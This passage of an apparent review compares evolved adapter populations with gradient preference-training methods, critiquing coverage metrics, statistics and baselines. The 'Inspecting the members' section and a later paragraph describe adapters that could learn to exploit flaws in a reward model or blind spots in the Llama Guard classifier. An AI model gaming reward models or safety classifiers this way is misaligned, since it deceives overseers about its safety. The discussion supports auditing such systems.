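Other researchers evolve a population but avoid this choice by merging its members at the end. *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD* (Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) introduced CycleQD, which starts with three versions of Llama-3-8B that gradient descent has already trained, one each for coding, operating a computer and querying databases. It keeps one archive for each skill, in which performance on that skill is the measure of quality and performance on the other two determines a model's cell. The algorithm switches to the next archive after every generation. As in EvoPref, the cells are defined by scores rather than kinds of answer.

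CycleQD's crossover takes a weighted average of the parents' complete updates, so it avoids the problem with factors. The weights can be negative but always add up to one. Without mutation, every descendant is therefore a mixture of the three original experts, and two numbers are enough to specify it. This search is much smaller than one over 6.8 million parameters, and gradient descent has already done most of the learning.

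Mutation lets the search go beyond these mixtures, but the type of mutation matters. Kuroki and colleagues compared several versions by their average score on the three skills.

| Version of CycleQD | Average score |
|---|---|
| No mutation | 49.4 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 48.5 |
| SVD-based mutation | 51.7 |
| SVD-based mutation, with better models chosen more often as parents | 52.4 |

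CycleQD's SVD-based mutation splits each update into components and randomly changes their strength, so it adjusts what the model has already learned instead of adding noise in every direction. Random noise, the kind of mutation EvoPref uses, did slightly worse than no mutation in CycleQD. EvoPref might not show the same pattern, because the difference is small and CycleQD starts with trained experts rather than random adapters.

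After 1,200 generations, CycleQD merges the best model from each archive into one. The merged model scored 52.4, compared with 47.0 for a model trained by gradient descent on an untuned mix of all three datasets. Merging the three experts in proportions chosen by NSGA-II gave 51.6, so most of the improvement did not require quality-diversity search. CycleQD's merging method comes from earlier work by Akiba and colleagues, who used evolution to combine whole existing models without training them further.

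Merging can also lose what made the original models useful. When Kuroki and colleagues merged pairs of image models, the best merged model kept 97% of its parents' performance on average and the worst kept 62%. Merges of less similar parents tended to perform worse. This matters for preferences because a merged model gives every user the same balance between them. Averaging a coffee model with a tea model might produce one that can suggest either drink, or one that does neither well.

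### Inspecting the members

Keeping the adapters separate gives a developer more models to check. Guo and colleagues warn that the search could find "adversarial alignments", and say that people deploying it need to inspect archive members and set up monitoring first. An adapter that had learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model or in Llama Guard would score well, so the search would keep it in the archive.

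Guo and colleagues read 100 responses, fewer than one for each of the 187 adapters in the archive. Someone would need to check about 300 responses from each adapter to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of its responses, or about 56,000 responses in total. Llama Guard could screen them automatically, but it would miss the same faults it missed during the search. A developer who plans to use only three adapters could check about 900 responses instead.

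## Does the evolved population cover more preferences than gradient training?

Two experiments, both from the group that developed EvoPref, compare an evolved population of adapters directly with gradient-based preference training. The population covered more modes in both, where a mode is a cluster of similar prompts in the first experiment and a region in a space of possible answers in the second. In both experiments, the evolved side also had advantages unrelated to evolution, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of evolution's effect until those advantages are separated out.

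### How the comparison worked

Guo and colleagues ran each method 30 times with different random seeds, starting from the same Mistral model. Every run had 48 GPU-hours and trained adapters of the same size. The four gradient-based baselines were DPO, IPO, ORPO and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which learns from individual answers labelled good or bad. The training data were the 170,000 preference pairs in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic.

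The evolutionary baselines included MOEA/D and SMS-EMOA, each with a population of 32. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is a single-objective method that adjusts its search directions based on successful candidates. It optimised a weighted sum of helpfulness (0.4), harmlessness (0.3) and honesty (0.3), and returned one model.

The main measure is preference coverage. The researchers sorted prompts into 50 clusters and counted a cluster as covered if accuracy on it exceeded 60%:

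$$\text{coverage} = \frac{100\%}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\mathbf{1}\,[\,a_j > 0.6\,]$$

Here $a_j$ is the accuracy on cluster $j$, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They chose 60% because it is significantly better than chance at their cluster sizes. They don't define accuracy, but if chance means 50%, the model was probably choosing between two answers, and each cluster had roughly 70 prompts or more.

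The collapse rate is the share of prompts with more than 90% "template similarity", a term the paper does not define. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences the responses share, so a lower value means more varied wording. The table gives medians over the 30 runs.

| Method | Models | Coverage | Collapse rate | Self-BLEU | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 67.1% | 23.3% | 0.414 | 74.9% |
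| ORPO | 1 | 70.0% | 20.6% | 0.389 | 75.0% |
| CMA-ES | 1 | 72.5% | 18.1% | 0.361 | 74.0% |
| MOEA/D | population of 32 | 76.9% | 15.5% | 0.342 | 74.5% |
| SMS-EMOA | population of 32 | 78.2% | 14.1% | 0.327 | 74.8% |
| EvoPref | over 100 | 82.5% | 11.0% | 0.297 | 75.5% |

RewardBench tests whether a model ranks the better of two answers higher. IPO scored 73.8% on it and KTO 74.1%, but there are no coverage figures for either.

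Guo and colleagues report an 18% improvement in coverage over ORPO and a 47% reduction in collapse. Both percentages are relative. In absolute terms, coverage rose by 12.5 points, or about six of the 50 clusters, and the collapse rate fell by 9.6 points. EvoPref's coverage is 4.3 points higher than SMS-EMOA's, or about two clusters. On RewardBench, EvoPref is half a point ahead of ORPO.

EvoPref also did better on prompts from outside the training data. On 500 real user queries from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, its coverage was 79.8%, compared with 67.1% for ORPO. If the researchers again used 50 clusters, each had only ten queries on average. A model guessing at random between two answers would exceed the 60% threshold on a ten-query cluster 17% of the time.

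### Can a collapsed model score well on coverage?

A model can cover a cluster without serving everyone whose preferences are in it. Suppose a cluster has 100 comparisons between coffee and tea, and labellers chose coffee in 70 of them. If accuracy means agreement with the labels, a model that always ranks coffee higher is 70% accurate, so the cluster counts as covered. If every cluster were like this one, the model would have 100% coverage, but it would still rank coffee higher for people who prefer tea.

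A minority within a cluster can't affect the score unless it is large. Measuring the neglect of minority preferences would require labels that record who preferred what.

### One model against more than a hundred

EvoPref's coverage score is for an archive of many adapters, while the DPO and ORPO scores are each for a single model. Guo and colleagues do not explain how they combined the adapters' accuracies into one coverage figure, and the meaning of the result depends on the method they used.

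If EvoPref's coverage score counts every cluster on which any adapter in the archive exceeds 60%, having more models would raise the score almost automatically. ORPO misses 30% of the clusters. If a second model with the same overall coverage covered just over 40% of the clusters ORPO missed, the pair would match EvoPref's 82.5%. If the two models' failures were independent, the pair would cover 91%.

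A model could also pass under this rule by luck. On a cluster of 70 prompts, a model that guessed would score above 60% about 4% of the time. If 20 models guessed independently, the chance of at least one passing would be about even. With 187 models, the average size of EvoPref's archive, at least one would almost certainly pass. Real adapters share a base model and make many of the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still favour the larger set.

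If the reported coverage is instead an average over the archive's members, having more models would give EvoPref no direct advantage. A typical evolved adapter would then cover six more clusters than an ORPO model, which would be strong evidence for evolution.

Another of their tests is weak evidence that they did not use the any-adapter rule. When they divided each score into 20 intervals instead of 10, the archive had room for more adapters, yet coverage fell from 82.5% to 81.4%. Under the any-adapter rule, one success is enough, so adding adapters can't lower coverage. But the finer grid also changed which adapters were available for crossover, so the drop could have come from the difference between the two searches.

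The same uncertainty affects the other diversity measures. If one adapter always suggests coffee and another always suggests tea, a sample that mixes their answers looks varied. Self-BLEU and the collapse rate would both improve even though no single model had become less repetitive.

CMA-ES and ORPO each return one model, so comparing them keeps the numbers equal. CMA-ES covered 2.5 points more than ORPO, or about one cluster, and scored a point lower on RewardBench. But the setup behind this result is unclear. Standard CMA-ES keeps a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. For adapters with 6.8 million weights, that is about 46 trillion entries, far too many for the 24 gigabytes of peak memory that Guo and colleagues report. They must have used a simplified version or searched fewer dimensions, but they don't specify which.

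They also report that 23% of the final archive's members lie in regions of the score space that no gradient run visited. They present this as evidence that evolution finds what gradient descent misses, but it also implies that gradient runs visited the regions of the other 77%, or about 144 adapters in an average archive. Four gradient methods with 30 runs each produce only 120 final models, so the count probably includes intermediate versions or uses regions larger than the archive's cells. Either way, gradient training seems to have reached most of the same trade-offs across its runs, but it kept only one model from each run, whereas EvoPref kept every model that qualified for its archive.

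### The methods had different teachers

EvoPref and the gradient methods also learned from different information. DPO and related methods learned from human choices between answers, while EvoPref selected adapters using a helpfulness reward model, the Llama Guard safety classifier and 100 questions from TruthfulQA. Two of those three are also used in the final tests.

| Test | DPO | ORPO | EvoPref | EvoPref-Best |
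|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 74.9% | 75.0% | 75.5% | 74.8% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.51 | 7.58 | 7.62 | 7.53 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.8% | 51.5% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| Safe responses | 89.2% | 89.7% | 91.2% | 93.8% |

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades multi-turn conversations. The safety test uses 500 adversarial prompts, and Llama Guard decides which responses are safe. EvoPref-Best is a single adapter, chosen for safety, so it offers the clearest one-to-one comparison in the study. It beats ORPO on the two tests that overlap with EvoPref's selection scores and falls slightly behind on the two that don't. An adapter chosen for helpfulness might do better on RewardBench, but there are no results for one.

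The 100 TruthfulQA questions that guided the search are among the 817 in the test. EvoPref's 1.8-point lead over ORPO is about 15 questions, so 15 more correct answers on those 100 questions would account for all of it. EvoPref-Best's lead is about 28 questions, which is harder to explain by the overlap alone. The adapter would need to answer about 79 of the 100 correctly, while ORPO's average rate would give 51 or 52. Scoring only the other 717 questions would remove the doubt with no extra work.

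Llama Guard is a harder problem, because an adapter may have learned to exploit the classifier's blind spots during the search, and new prompts don't remove them. On HarmBench, another set of adversarial prompts, EvoPref-Best gave safe responses 91.2% of the time and ORPO 86.4%. The advantage therefore carries over to new attacks, but Guo and colleagues don't identify the judge. They also compared an adapter picked for safety with a model that wasn't. A refusal usually counts as safe, so a test of how often each model refuses harmless requests would help.

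The gradient methods may also have had less tuning. Guo and colleagues chose EvoPref's settings after preliminary tests on a validation set, while all four gradient methods used the same learning rate. DPO used $\beta = 0.1$, at which its optimum strongly favours the majority's answer, so trying several values would have been a simple check.

Equal compute doesn't remove this concern. Training a single DPO model for forty-eight GPU-hours is not obviously better than training it for twelve, because the loss keeps rewarding more extreme ratios on pairs with one label. A developer who wanted coverage would more sensibly divide the time among several models. The researchers accept that well-tuned gradient methods may produce a competitive single model faster.

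### What did the model cover before training?

None of the tables includes the Mistral model before training, so they don't show whether DPO changed coverage. The best clue is the "Random" row in the ablation table, which is probably the paper's random-search baseline. It covered 68.8% of clusters, compared with 67.1% for DPO, and its self-BLEU of 0.379 was better than either gradient method's. It did worse on RewardBench, at 71.3%.

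Random adapters with small weights behave much like the base model, so the base model's coverage may also be about 69%. In that case, DPO and ORPO each changed coverage by less than one cluster while improving quality by three or four points. Gradient training would not have caused a collapse on this measure, and EvoPref would have added coverage that the base model lacked.

Other work makes both possibilities plausible. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compared two versions of Llama-3-8B and found that the base model gave more varied answers and the aligned model better ones. But Mistral-7B-Instruct had already been through instruction training, so it may have lost some variety before the experiment began. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) also started with an instruction-trained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,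 and trained it for 1,000 steps with DPO or GRPO. Reward generally rose, while the number of functionally different answers did not collapse and sometimes increased. Without the starting model for comparison, we can't tell whether a method preserves variety or creates it.

### Two sets of figures that need explaining

Some of the coverage figures are hard to reconcile with the definition. With 50 clusters, each run's coverage must be a multiple of 2%. The median of 30 runs is halfway between the 15th and 16th values, so it must be a whole percentage. ORPO's 70.0% fits, but 67.1%, 72.5%, 76.9%, 78.2% and 82.5% do not. The tests of EvoPref's settings used 15 runs each, so each median is a single run's result and should be an even percentage, but none of the medians for the 12 alternative settings is.

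This is unexplained, but does not prove an error. If the researchers evaluated each model several times and averaged the results, a run's coverage could take other values. Averaging over the members of an archive would have the same effect for EvoPref, but not for DPO, which has only one model. The results of the individual runs would settle the question.

The other discrepancy concerns the half-point lead on RewardBench. Guo and colleagues compared EvoPref with seven methods and applied Holm's correction, which guards against chance findings across many tests. It multiplies the smallest p-value by seven, the next by six and so on, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. The p-value for ORPO is 0.018, the fifth smallest, so the corrected value is 0.018 × 3 = 0.054. Guo and colleagues report 0.036. The values for MOEA/D and SMS-EMOA also become 0.054, so none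 of the three differences is significant at the usual 5% level. It is safer to say that EvoPref matched the best baselines on RewardBench than that it beat them.

The coverage difference has a p-value below 0.001 and would easily remain significant after the correction. But this p-value reflects only variation between random seeds, since every run used the same base model and training dataset. There are only 50 clusters from which to judge whether the result would hold for other kinds of prompt. If EvoPref covered six clusters that ORPO missed and lost none, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.03. If it gained nine and lost three, the net difference would be the same, but the p-value would be 0.15.

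### What the ablations show

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes. These tests are more informative than the comparison with DPO, because every version evolves adapters using the same three scores.

| Version of EvoPref | Coverage | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.5% | 75.5% |
| Population of 64 instead of 32 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Without crossover | 79.0% | 74.7% |
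| Population of 8 | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| Without the archive | 71.2% | 73.1% |
| Without crowding distance | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| Random | 68.8% | 71.3% |

Without crowding distance, EvoPref's preference coverage is exactly the same as ORPO's. The advantage therefore depends on a selection rule that favours isolated candidates, and mutation, crossover and a population are not enough to produce it. This agrees with the theoretical argument that dominance alone is too weak, although crowding distance has known flaws with three objectives.

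Removing the archive lowers coverage by almost as much, but the cause is less clear. Without it, crossover has no archive members to blend with, and the method presumably returns a population of 32 instead of an archive of about 187. Some of the 11.3-point drop could come from worse search and some from having fewer models to count. MOEA/D and SMS-EMOA, which also have populations of 32 and no such archive, cover 76.9% and 78.2%, more than the NSGA-II part of EvoPref covers on its own.

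The advantage doesn't depend on finely tuned settings. Guo and colleagues varied the mutation size, crossover probability, grid and tournament size, and the worst result was 74.3%, still above ORPO. They argue that diversity mechanisms are essential, and the evidence supports this within their evolutionary algorithm. But no version combines gradient training with a diversity mechanism, so the ablations can't show whether gradient training would benefit equally from one.

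### A second experiment with 28 gradient-trained models

The first author's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), compares another version of EvoPref with the missing kind of baseline. This version evolves 32 adapters on Llama-3-8B for 200 generations and has two objectives instead of three. One is the score from a reward model. The other is the distance between an adapter's behaviour and that of its nearest neighbour, measured by converting responses into points in a three-dimensional space. It therefore selects directly for different behaviour, which the first version did not.

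Coverage here is the share of cells covered in a 75-cell grid of behaviours, so these figures are not comparable with those from the first experiment, even though EvoPref's coverage is about 82% in both.

| Method | Coverage | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 34.7% | 0.88 |
| 28 DPO models with different seeds | 54.3% | 0.86 |
| MO-RLHF | 63.8% | 0.85 |
| Group DPO | 68.4% | 0.84 |
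| EvoPref (28 adapters) | 81.7% | 0.83 |

EvoPref leads a single DPO model by 47.0 points. Training 28 DPO models that differ only in their random seeds closes 19.6 points of that gap, or about two fifths, so the number of models clearly matters. But EvoPref still leads by 27.4 points with the same number of adapters, which is the best evidence so far that its advantage doesn't come only from having more models.

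Group DPO and MO-RLHF, which are gradient methods designed for several groups or objectives, have higher coverage than the 28 ordinary DPO models. Guo calls MO-RLHF the strongest baseline and reports that EvoPref leads it by 17.9 points, but Group DPO has higher coverage than MO-RLHF, and EvoPref leads it by 13.3 points. A gradient method with a different objective therefore closes more than 70% of the gap between DPO and EvoPref. In the table, average reward falls with each increase in coverage, though Guo notes that the best single adapter scores 0.87, close to DPO.

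The test also favours EvoPref, though not through the number of models. The grid appears to divide the same kind of behaviour space that EvoPref's second objective uses. If so, EvoPref selected models for spread in the same space where the researchers measured it, while nothing in the training of the 28 DPO models encouraged them to differ. Twenty-eight models trained on different data, or with different weights on the objectives, would be a tougher comparison.

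The thesis is also inconsistent about how it measures coverage and how evolution starts. Coverage of 81.7% means about 61 cells, more than twice the number of adapters (28), and a single DPO model covers 26 cells, so the measure must count the cells that individual answers reach. But the thesis's proof about coverage assumes that moving one adapter changes at most one cell, in which case 28 adapters could cover at most 37% of the grid. The text also describes a random starting population, while a figure caption describes one that starts from DPO. If the caption is right, gradient training contributed to the result, and the experiment tests evolution as an addition to gradient training rather than a substitute for it.

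### Replications and rival methods

As of October 2026, EvoPref appears to have no public code and no replication by another group. One copy of the paper carries a reference line for GECCO 2026, a conference on evolutionary computation, but that alone doesn't establish that the conference accepted it. Guo and colleagues say preliminary experiments with a 13-billion-weight model showed similar trends, but they give no figures. They also acknowledge that human evaluation would strengthen their claims.

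Researchers working on gradient methods have not supplied the missing comparison with evolved populations. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a reinforcement learning method for producing answers that are both varied and good. It compares this method with repeated sampling, a prompting technique and two other training methods designed for diversity, but not with an evolved population. EvoPref's baselines include no gradient method designed for diversity, and they omit rewarded soups, which Guo and colleagues discuss but did not run. Both groups have so far compared their methods mainly with similar ones and with ordinary training.

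### An experiment that would settle the question

A fair test would vary the search method and the number of models separately. All versions would start from the same model, use the same three scores and have the same budget. Gradient training can use these scores through reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each answer and not the derivative of a safety classifier.

| Version | Search method | Models returned |
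|---|---|---|
| A | none (the starting model) | 1 |
| B | gradient | 1 |
| C | gradient, with 32 different balances of the scores | 32 |
| D | evolution | 1 |
| E | evolution, with selection for diversity | 32 |
| F | evolution, starting from gradient-trained adapters | 32 |

Comparing C with E would isolate the effect of the search method. Comparing B with C, and D with E, would show how much coverage comes from returning a varied set instead of one model. Version F would show whether evolution adds anything once most of the learning has come from gradient training, as it had in CycleQD.

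A developer could run Version C in 48 GPU-hours by training one adapter for 16 hours and then continuing from it in 32 different directions for an hour each. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* describes a gradient method that follows user-chosen weights, but it learns from preference pairs instead of scores, so the other versions would need the same pairs. The models can also share most of their computation. *POETS* (2026) trains an ensemble of small adapters on one model's last layer, using little more compute than training a single policy. Giving each member its own random weighting of the training examples made the ensemble more diverse, and so did raising the adapters' rank from 16 to 256. EvoPref's comparison fixed the rank at 16 for every method, which may suit evolution better than a gradient-trained set.

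The test should also involve people whose preferences are known to conflict, such as some who want brief answers and others who want thorough ones. Each person would compare a few pairs of answers, and a fixed rule would use those choices to assign them an adapter. They would then rate its answers to new prompts without knowing which method had produced it. A group would count as served if most of its members preferred the assigned adapter to the starting model. This would measure the results for all users, including those assigned the wrong adapter. Reporting results for the average adapter and the best possible assignment would show how much the outcome depends on the rule. The test would need many more than 50 groups or clusters, and judges who took no part in training.

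A rougher check would need no new training. Guo and colleagues could score their 30 existing ORPO models, one for each seed, together as if they were an archive. Those models took 30 times as much compute as one EvoPref run, so the comparison would favour gradient training. If the 30 models together covered much less than 82.5%, the number of models could not explain EvoPref's advantage. If they matched that figure, versions C and E would show whether gradient training could do so with equal compute.

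## Can gradient-based training be made to cover several modes?

Developers who want more variety can keep gradient descent and change what it optimises. They can alter the penalty, the target distribution, the reward, or the number of groups whose preferences count. They can also train several models instead of one. These methods preserve different kinds of mode, so the meaning of "mode" depends on the method.

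### Changing the penalty

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty under which the best model gives each answer as often as people prefer it. Suppose the objective is the average of $r + R(\pi)$, where $R$ is an unknown function of an answer's probability $\pi$. At the optimum, $r + R + \pi R'$ must be equal for all answers. If the optimum is also to match preferences, $r$ must equal $\log \pi$ plus a constant. Combining the two conditions gives $R = -\log \pi$, apart from terms that don't affect the result, so the objective is

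$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The average of $-\log \pi$ is the model's entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over more answers. The reference model no longer appears in the objective. If 60% of labellers prefer coffee to tea, the optimal model suggests coffee 60% of the time, whichever drink the reference model favoured.

In practice, this version wrote poor text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a model's words are, was 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the number of possible strings is the cause. For example, Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If a good answer scored 10 points above every one-token nonsense answer, it would be about 22,000 times as likely as any one of them, but less likely than all 32,000 combined. Standard RLHF avoids this because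 the reference model gives nonsense almost no probability.

Their conditional version restores the reference-model term only for answers that have low probability under that model. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is at least a threshold $\alpha$, the regulariser is still $-\log \pi$. Below the threshold, it is $-\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, as in standard RLHF with $\beta = 1$. Nonsense therefore stays rare, while the relative probabilities of answers above the threshold depend only on their rewards.

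To test the method, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt and compared the model's relative probabilities for them with the reward model's preference. The average divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. The Llama result comes from the setting with the largest gain; when they divided the rewards by 0.1 before training, the divergence fell only from 1.53 to 1.33.

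It is unclear how they applied the threshold. The 1.57 result used $\alpha = 0.3$, but at most three answers to a prompt can each have a probability of at least 0.3, and a 250-token reply almost never has one that high. They probably applied the threshold to individual tokens, which their proof about whole answers doesn't cover.

The better match also doesn't show that the model gave more kinds of answers. Replies grew from 108 to 254 tokens, while entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. If those entropies are per token, as their size suggests, total entropy for an average reply rose from about 113 to 201, entirely because replies were longer.

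Soft preference learning is a related method that splits the KL penalty in two. One part rewards entropy, with weight $\eta$, and the other rewards answers that the reference model considers likely, with weight $\beta$. The optimum is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\eta}\; e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$$

Equal weights give standard RLHF, while $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ give preference matching. Intermediate settings reduce the reference model's influence without removing it. If the reference model suggests coffee 10% of the time and 60% of labellers prefer it, the trained model suggests coffee 33% of the time with $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, compared with 14% when both weights are 1.

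*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence for tasks with checkable answers. According to *SAGE* (2026), weakening or replacing the KL penalty can help a model solve more problems over repeated attempts, but it often makes training unstable or lowers accuracy on the first attempt.

### Changing the target distribution

GX-Chen and colleagues use the reference model's own probabilities to cancel its bias. Their method, MARA, sets a reward threshold $\tau$ for good answers. It then picks an anchor $z$, which is the good answer that the reference model considers most likely. Answers below the threshold keep their reward, and every good answer $y$ gets

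$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]$$

With this reward, the standard RLHF optimum gives all good answers the same probability. Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%, and both are good answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, tea's reward is 0.22 higher than coffee's, so the optimum gives each drink a probability of 50%.

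On the task of producing either 1 or 2, almost all ordinary training runs collapsed, but many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often. On creative questions, the forward-KL version gave Qwen3-1.7B an average of 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.0 before training and after GRPO. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the gain is only suggestive. Diversity of meaning was no higher than under GRPO.

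MARA treats good answers equally instead of matching people's preferences between them. If both drinks pass the threshold, a 60-to-40 preference for coffee becomes an even split. If only coffee passes, MARA changes nothing, and coffee still gets 98% of the probability when the reference model favours neither drink and $\beta = 0.1$.

Inverse probability scaling instead corrects for how often each answer occurs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that suggests coffee nine times as often as tea also gets nine times as many updates about coffee. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the reward by the outcome's frequency:

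$$\tilde r(o) = \frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat p(o),\, \epsilon)}$$

Here $\hat p(o)$ is the share of sampled answers with outcome $o$, and $\epsilon$ prevents extreme values. Without a KL penalty, each outcome's share settles in proportion to its reward. As long as no share falls below $\epsilon$, the average scaled reward of a group of samples is the sum of the rewards of its distinct outcomes, which is the quality-diversity (QD) score of an archive with one cell per outcome.

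The clearest evidence that a gradient method can cover many modes within one model comes from tests on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has a finite list of valid answers. The table gives the share of those answers that each method recovered.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
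| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

FlowRL is also designed to spread probability according to reward, but it did worse than GRPO on two of the three tasks, so a varied target is not enough if training doesn't reach it. Inverse probability scaling also depends on the number of samples. With groups of four answers, it recovered only 17.6% of the causal graphs. With groups of 16, an outcome that occurs 1% of the time appears in only 15% of groups, so the method can rarely reinforce it.

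Another test had two equally rewarded outcomes, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven. GRPO came to produce the first almost every time, while the scaled version kept producing both at similar rates. The number of wordings could have the same effect as the number of paths. If coffee had 35 good wordings and tea had seven, MARA would make all 42 equally likely, so 83% of answers would be coffee. Inverse probability scaling would give each drink half of the answers, but a person or classifier would first have to group the wordings by drink.

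Rewards also need a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. Scores of 0.405 and 0 describe the same 60-to-40 preference as scores of 10.405 and 10. Yet coffee would get all the probability under the first pair and 51% under the second. Using $e^{r}$ as the reward would remove the problem and give the same target as preference matching.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* introduces distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), which adds a second term to GRPO's loss. For a group of $G$ sampled answers, it computes target shares $p_i$ proportional to $e^{r_i/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is now a temperature. It then compares them with the model's shares $q_i$, which are based on average log-probability per token:

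$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \frac{\lambda}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(p_i - q_i)^2$$

The added term raises the probability of any good answer whose share is too low, even when the model already has another good answer. On optimisation puzzles such as finding short routes, average solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9% of a standard solver's. On visual versions, it rose from 38.4% to 43.1%.

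The main results don't count the different solutions the model found, and DMPO's output had lower entropy than GRPO's. The paper interprets this as "structured diversity", but a model that uses only one better method could also produce better solutions. The paper's claim that answers end up with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$ fails when the answers differ in length. If every token has a probability of one half, a five-token answer and a ten-token answer have the same average probability per token, but the shorter one is 32 times as likely.

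### Changing the training pairs or the reward

Diverse preference optimisation changes only the pairs used for DPO. It samples several answers to each prompt, then picks a rare high-scoring answer as the winner and a common low-scoring one as the loser. If "coffee" and "tea" both score well but "tea" is rarer, "tea" becomes the winner, and "coffee" doesn't have to be the loser.

DARLING, a reinforcement learning method, multiplies an answer's quality by a measure of how much it differs from the others in its group. Suppose 12 of 16 answers suggest coffee, four suggest tea, and all have a quality of 0.8. If the measure is the share of the other answers that suggest a different drink, it is 0.8 for tea and 0.27 for coffee, so each tea answer gets a reward of 0.64 and each coffee answer gets 0.21. Because the two factors are multiplied, gibberish with a quality of zero gets no reward, however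 unusual it is, whereas it could be selected if novelty were a separate objective. But DARLING relies on a classifier to identify answers that mean the same thing, so it can miss the same differences as an archive with a learned descriptor.

For image generators, Chen and colleagues correct the reward model instead of rewarding variety. They noticed that HPS-v2.1 overrated glossy images, and that adding "realistic" to the prompt before scoring lowered such an image's score. Their method, D²-Align, learns a similar correction as a vector $b$ and adds it to the prompt's embedding $e$. Ignoring a step that rescales the vectors, the corrected embedding is

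$$\tilde e = e + (2\omega - 1)\,b, \qquad \omega > 1$$

where $\omega$ controls the strength of the correction. The first stage freezes the generator and adjusts $b$ to raise the corrected scores of its images. The second freezes $b$ and trains the generator on the corrected reward. Chen and colleagues report that this produced both more varied images and images that people preferred, compared with existing methods.

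It is not obvious why the first stage should help, since it looks for a correction that raises scores, while adding "realistic" lowered a score. Perhaps the correction makes images from the untrained generator score well already, leaving less to gain from making them all glossy.

### Representing groups

When a mode is the set of preferences that a group shares, the objective can represent each group separately. Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF uses one reward $r_u$ for each group $u$ and improves the result for whichever group is worst off:

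$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Suppose 80% of the people in an office give coffee a reward of 1 and tea 0, the other 20% do the reverse, and everyone gives water 0.7. Always suggesting coffee has the highest average reward, 0.8, but gives the tea drinkers 0. Without the KL penalty, the MaxMin optimum is to always suggest water, which gives both groups 0.7. This would count as complete collapse on a measure of output variety, although the model serves both groups reasonably well. The formula also doesn't weight groups by size, so one person with unusual tastes could determine the result if the developer treated them as a group.

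The data may not record who belongs to which group, so MaxMin-RLHF alternates between estimating group membership and fitting a reward model to each group. This works only if the data contain some evidence of the groups, such as several choices by the same person. In the earlier example, 80% of an office picks coffee nine times in ten and the rest pick it one time in ten. If each person chose twice, 65% would pick coffee both times, compared with only 55% if everyone picked it at the pooled rate of 74%. With one choice per person, the two cases would look identical.

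Latent-variable reward models avoid a fixed list of groups. They describe each person by a vector $z$, estimated from a few of that person's choices, and make the reward depend on it:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,z) - r(x,y_2,z)\big)$$

A language model trained with this reward can take $z$ as an input, which makes it steerable. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning doesn't require data that link choices to individuals. It predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range can indicate that people disagree about the answer, but it doesn't identify who disagrees.

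### Training for different trade-offs

If a mode is a trade-off between objectives, developers can train separately for each balance they want. Suppose they want a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, and already have a harmlessness reward model. Applying DPO's substitution to the weighted sum gives this loss for a helpfulness pair:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta m - (1-w)\,\Delta r_{\mathrm{harm}}}{w}\right)$$

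As before, $m$ is how much training has raised the log-ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, and $\Delta r_{\mathrm{harm}}$ is the winner's harmlessness score minus the loser's. If the more helpful answer is less safe, the loss requires a smaller increase in its probability. The developer must train a separate model for each value of $w$, or include $w$ in the prompt and train one model on many values.

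Developers can also avoid choosing weights. Guo and colleagues cite Sener and Koltun, who got better results on multi-task learning by treating it as multi-objective optimisation than by choosing weights heuristically. They find a step that improves every objective by taking the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients. If the gradients are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the shortest average is $(0.4, 0.8)$, and a small step in that direction improves both objectives equally. Training stops when no such step exists, which can happen even in a dent in the front. Each run produces one model, so covering several trade-offs takes several runs with different starting points or constraints.

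### Which trade-offs can weight interpolation reach?

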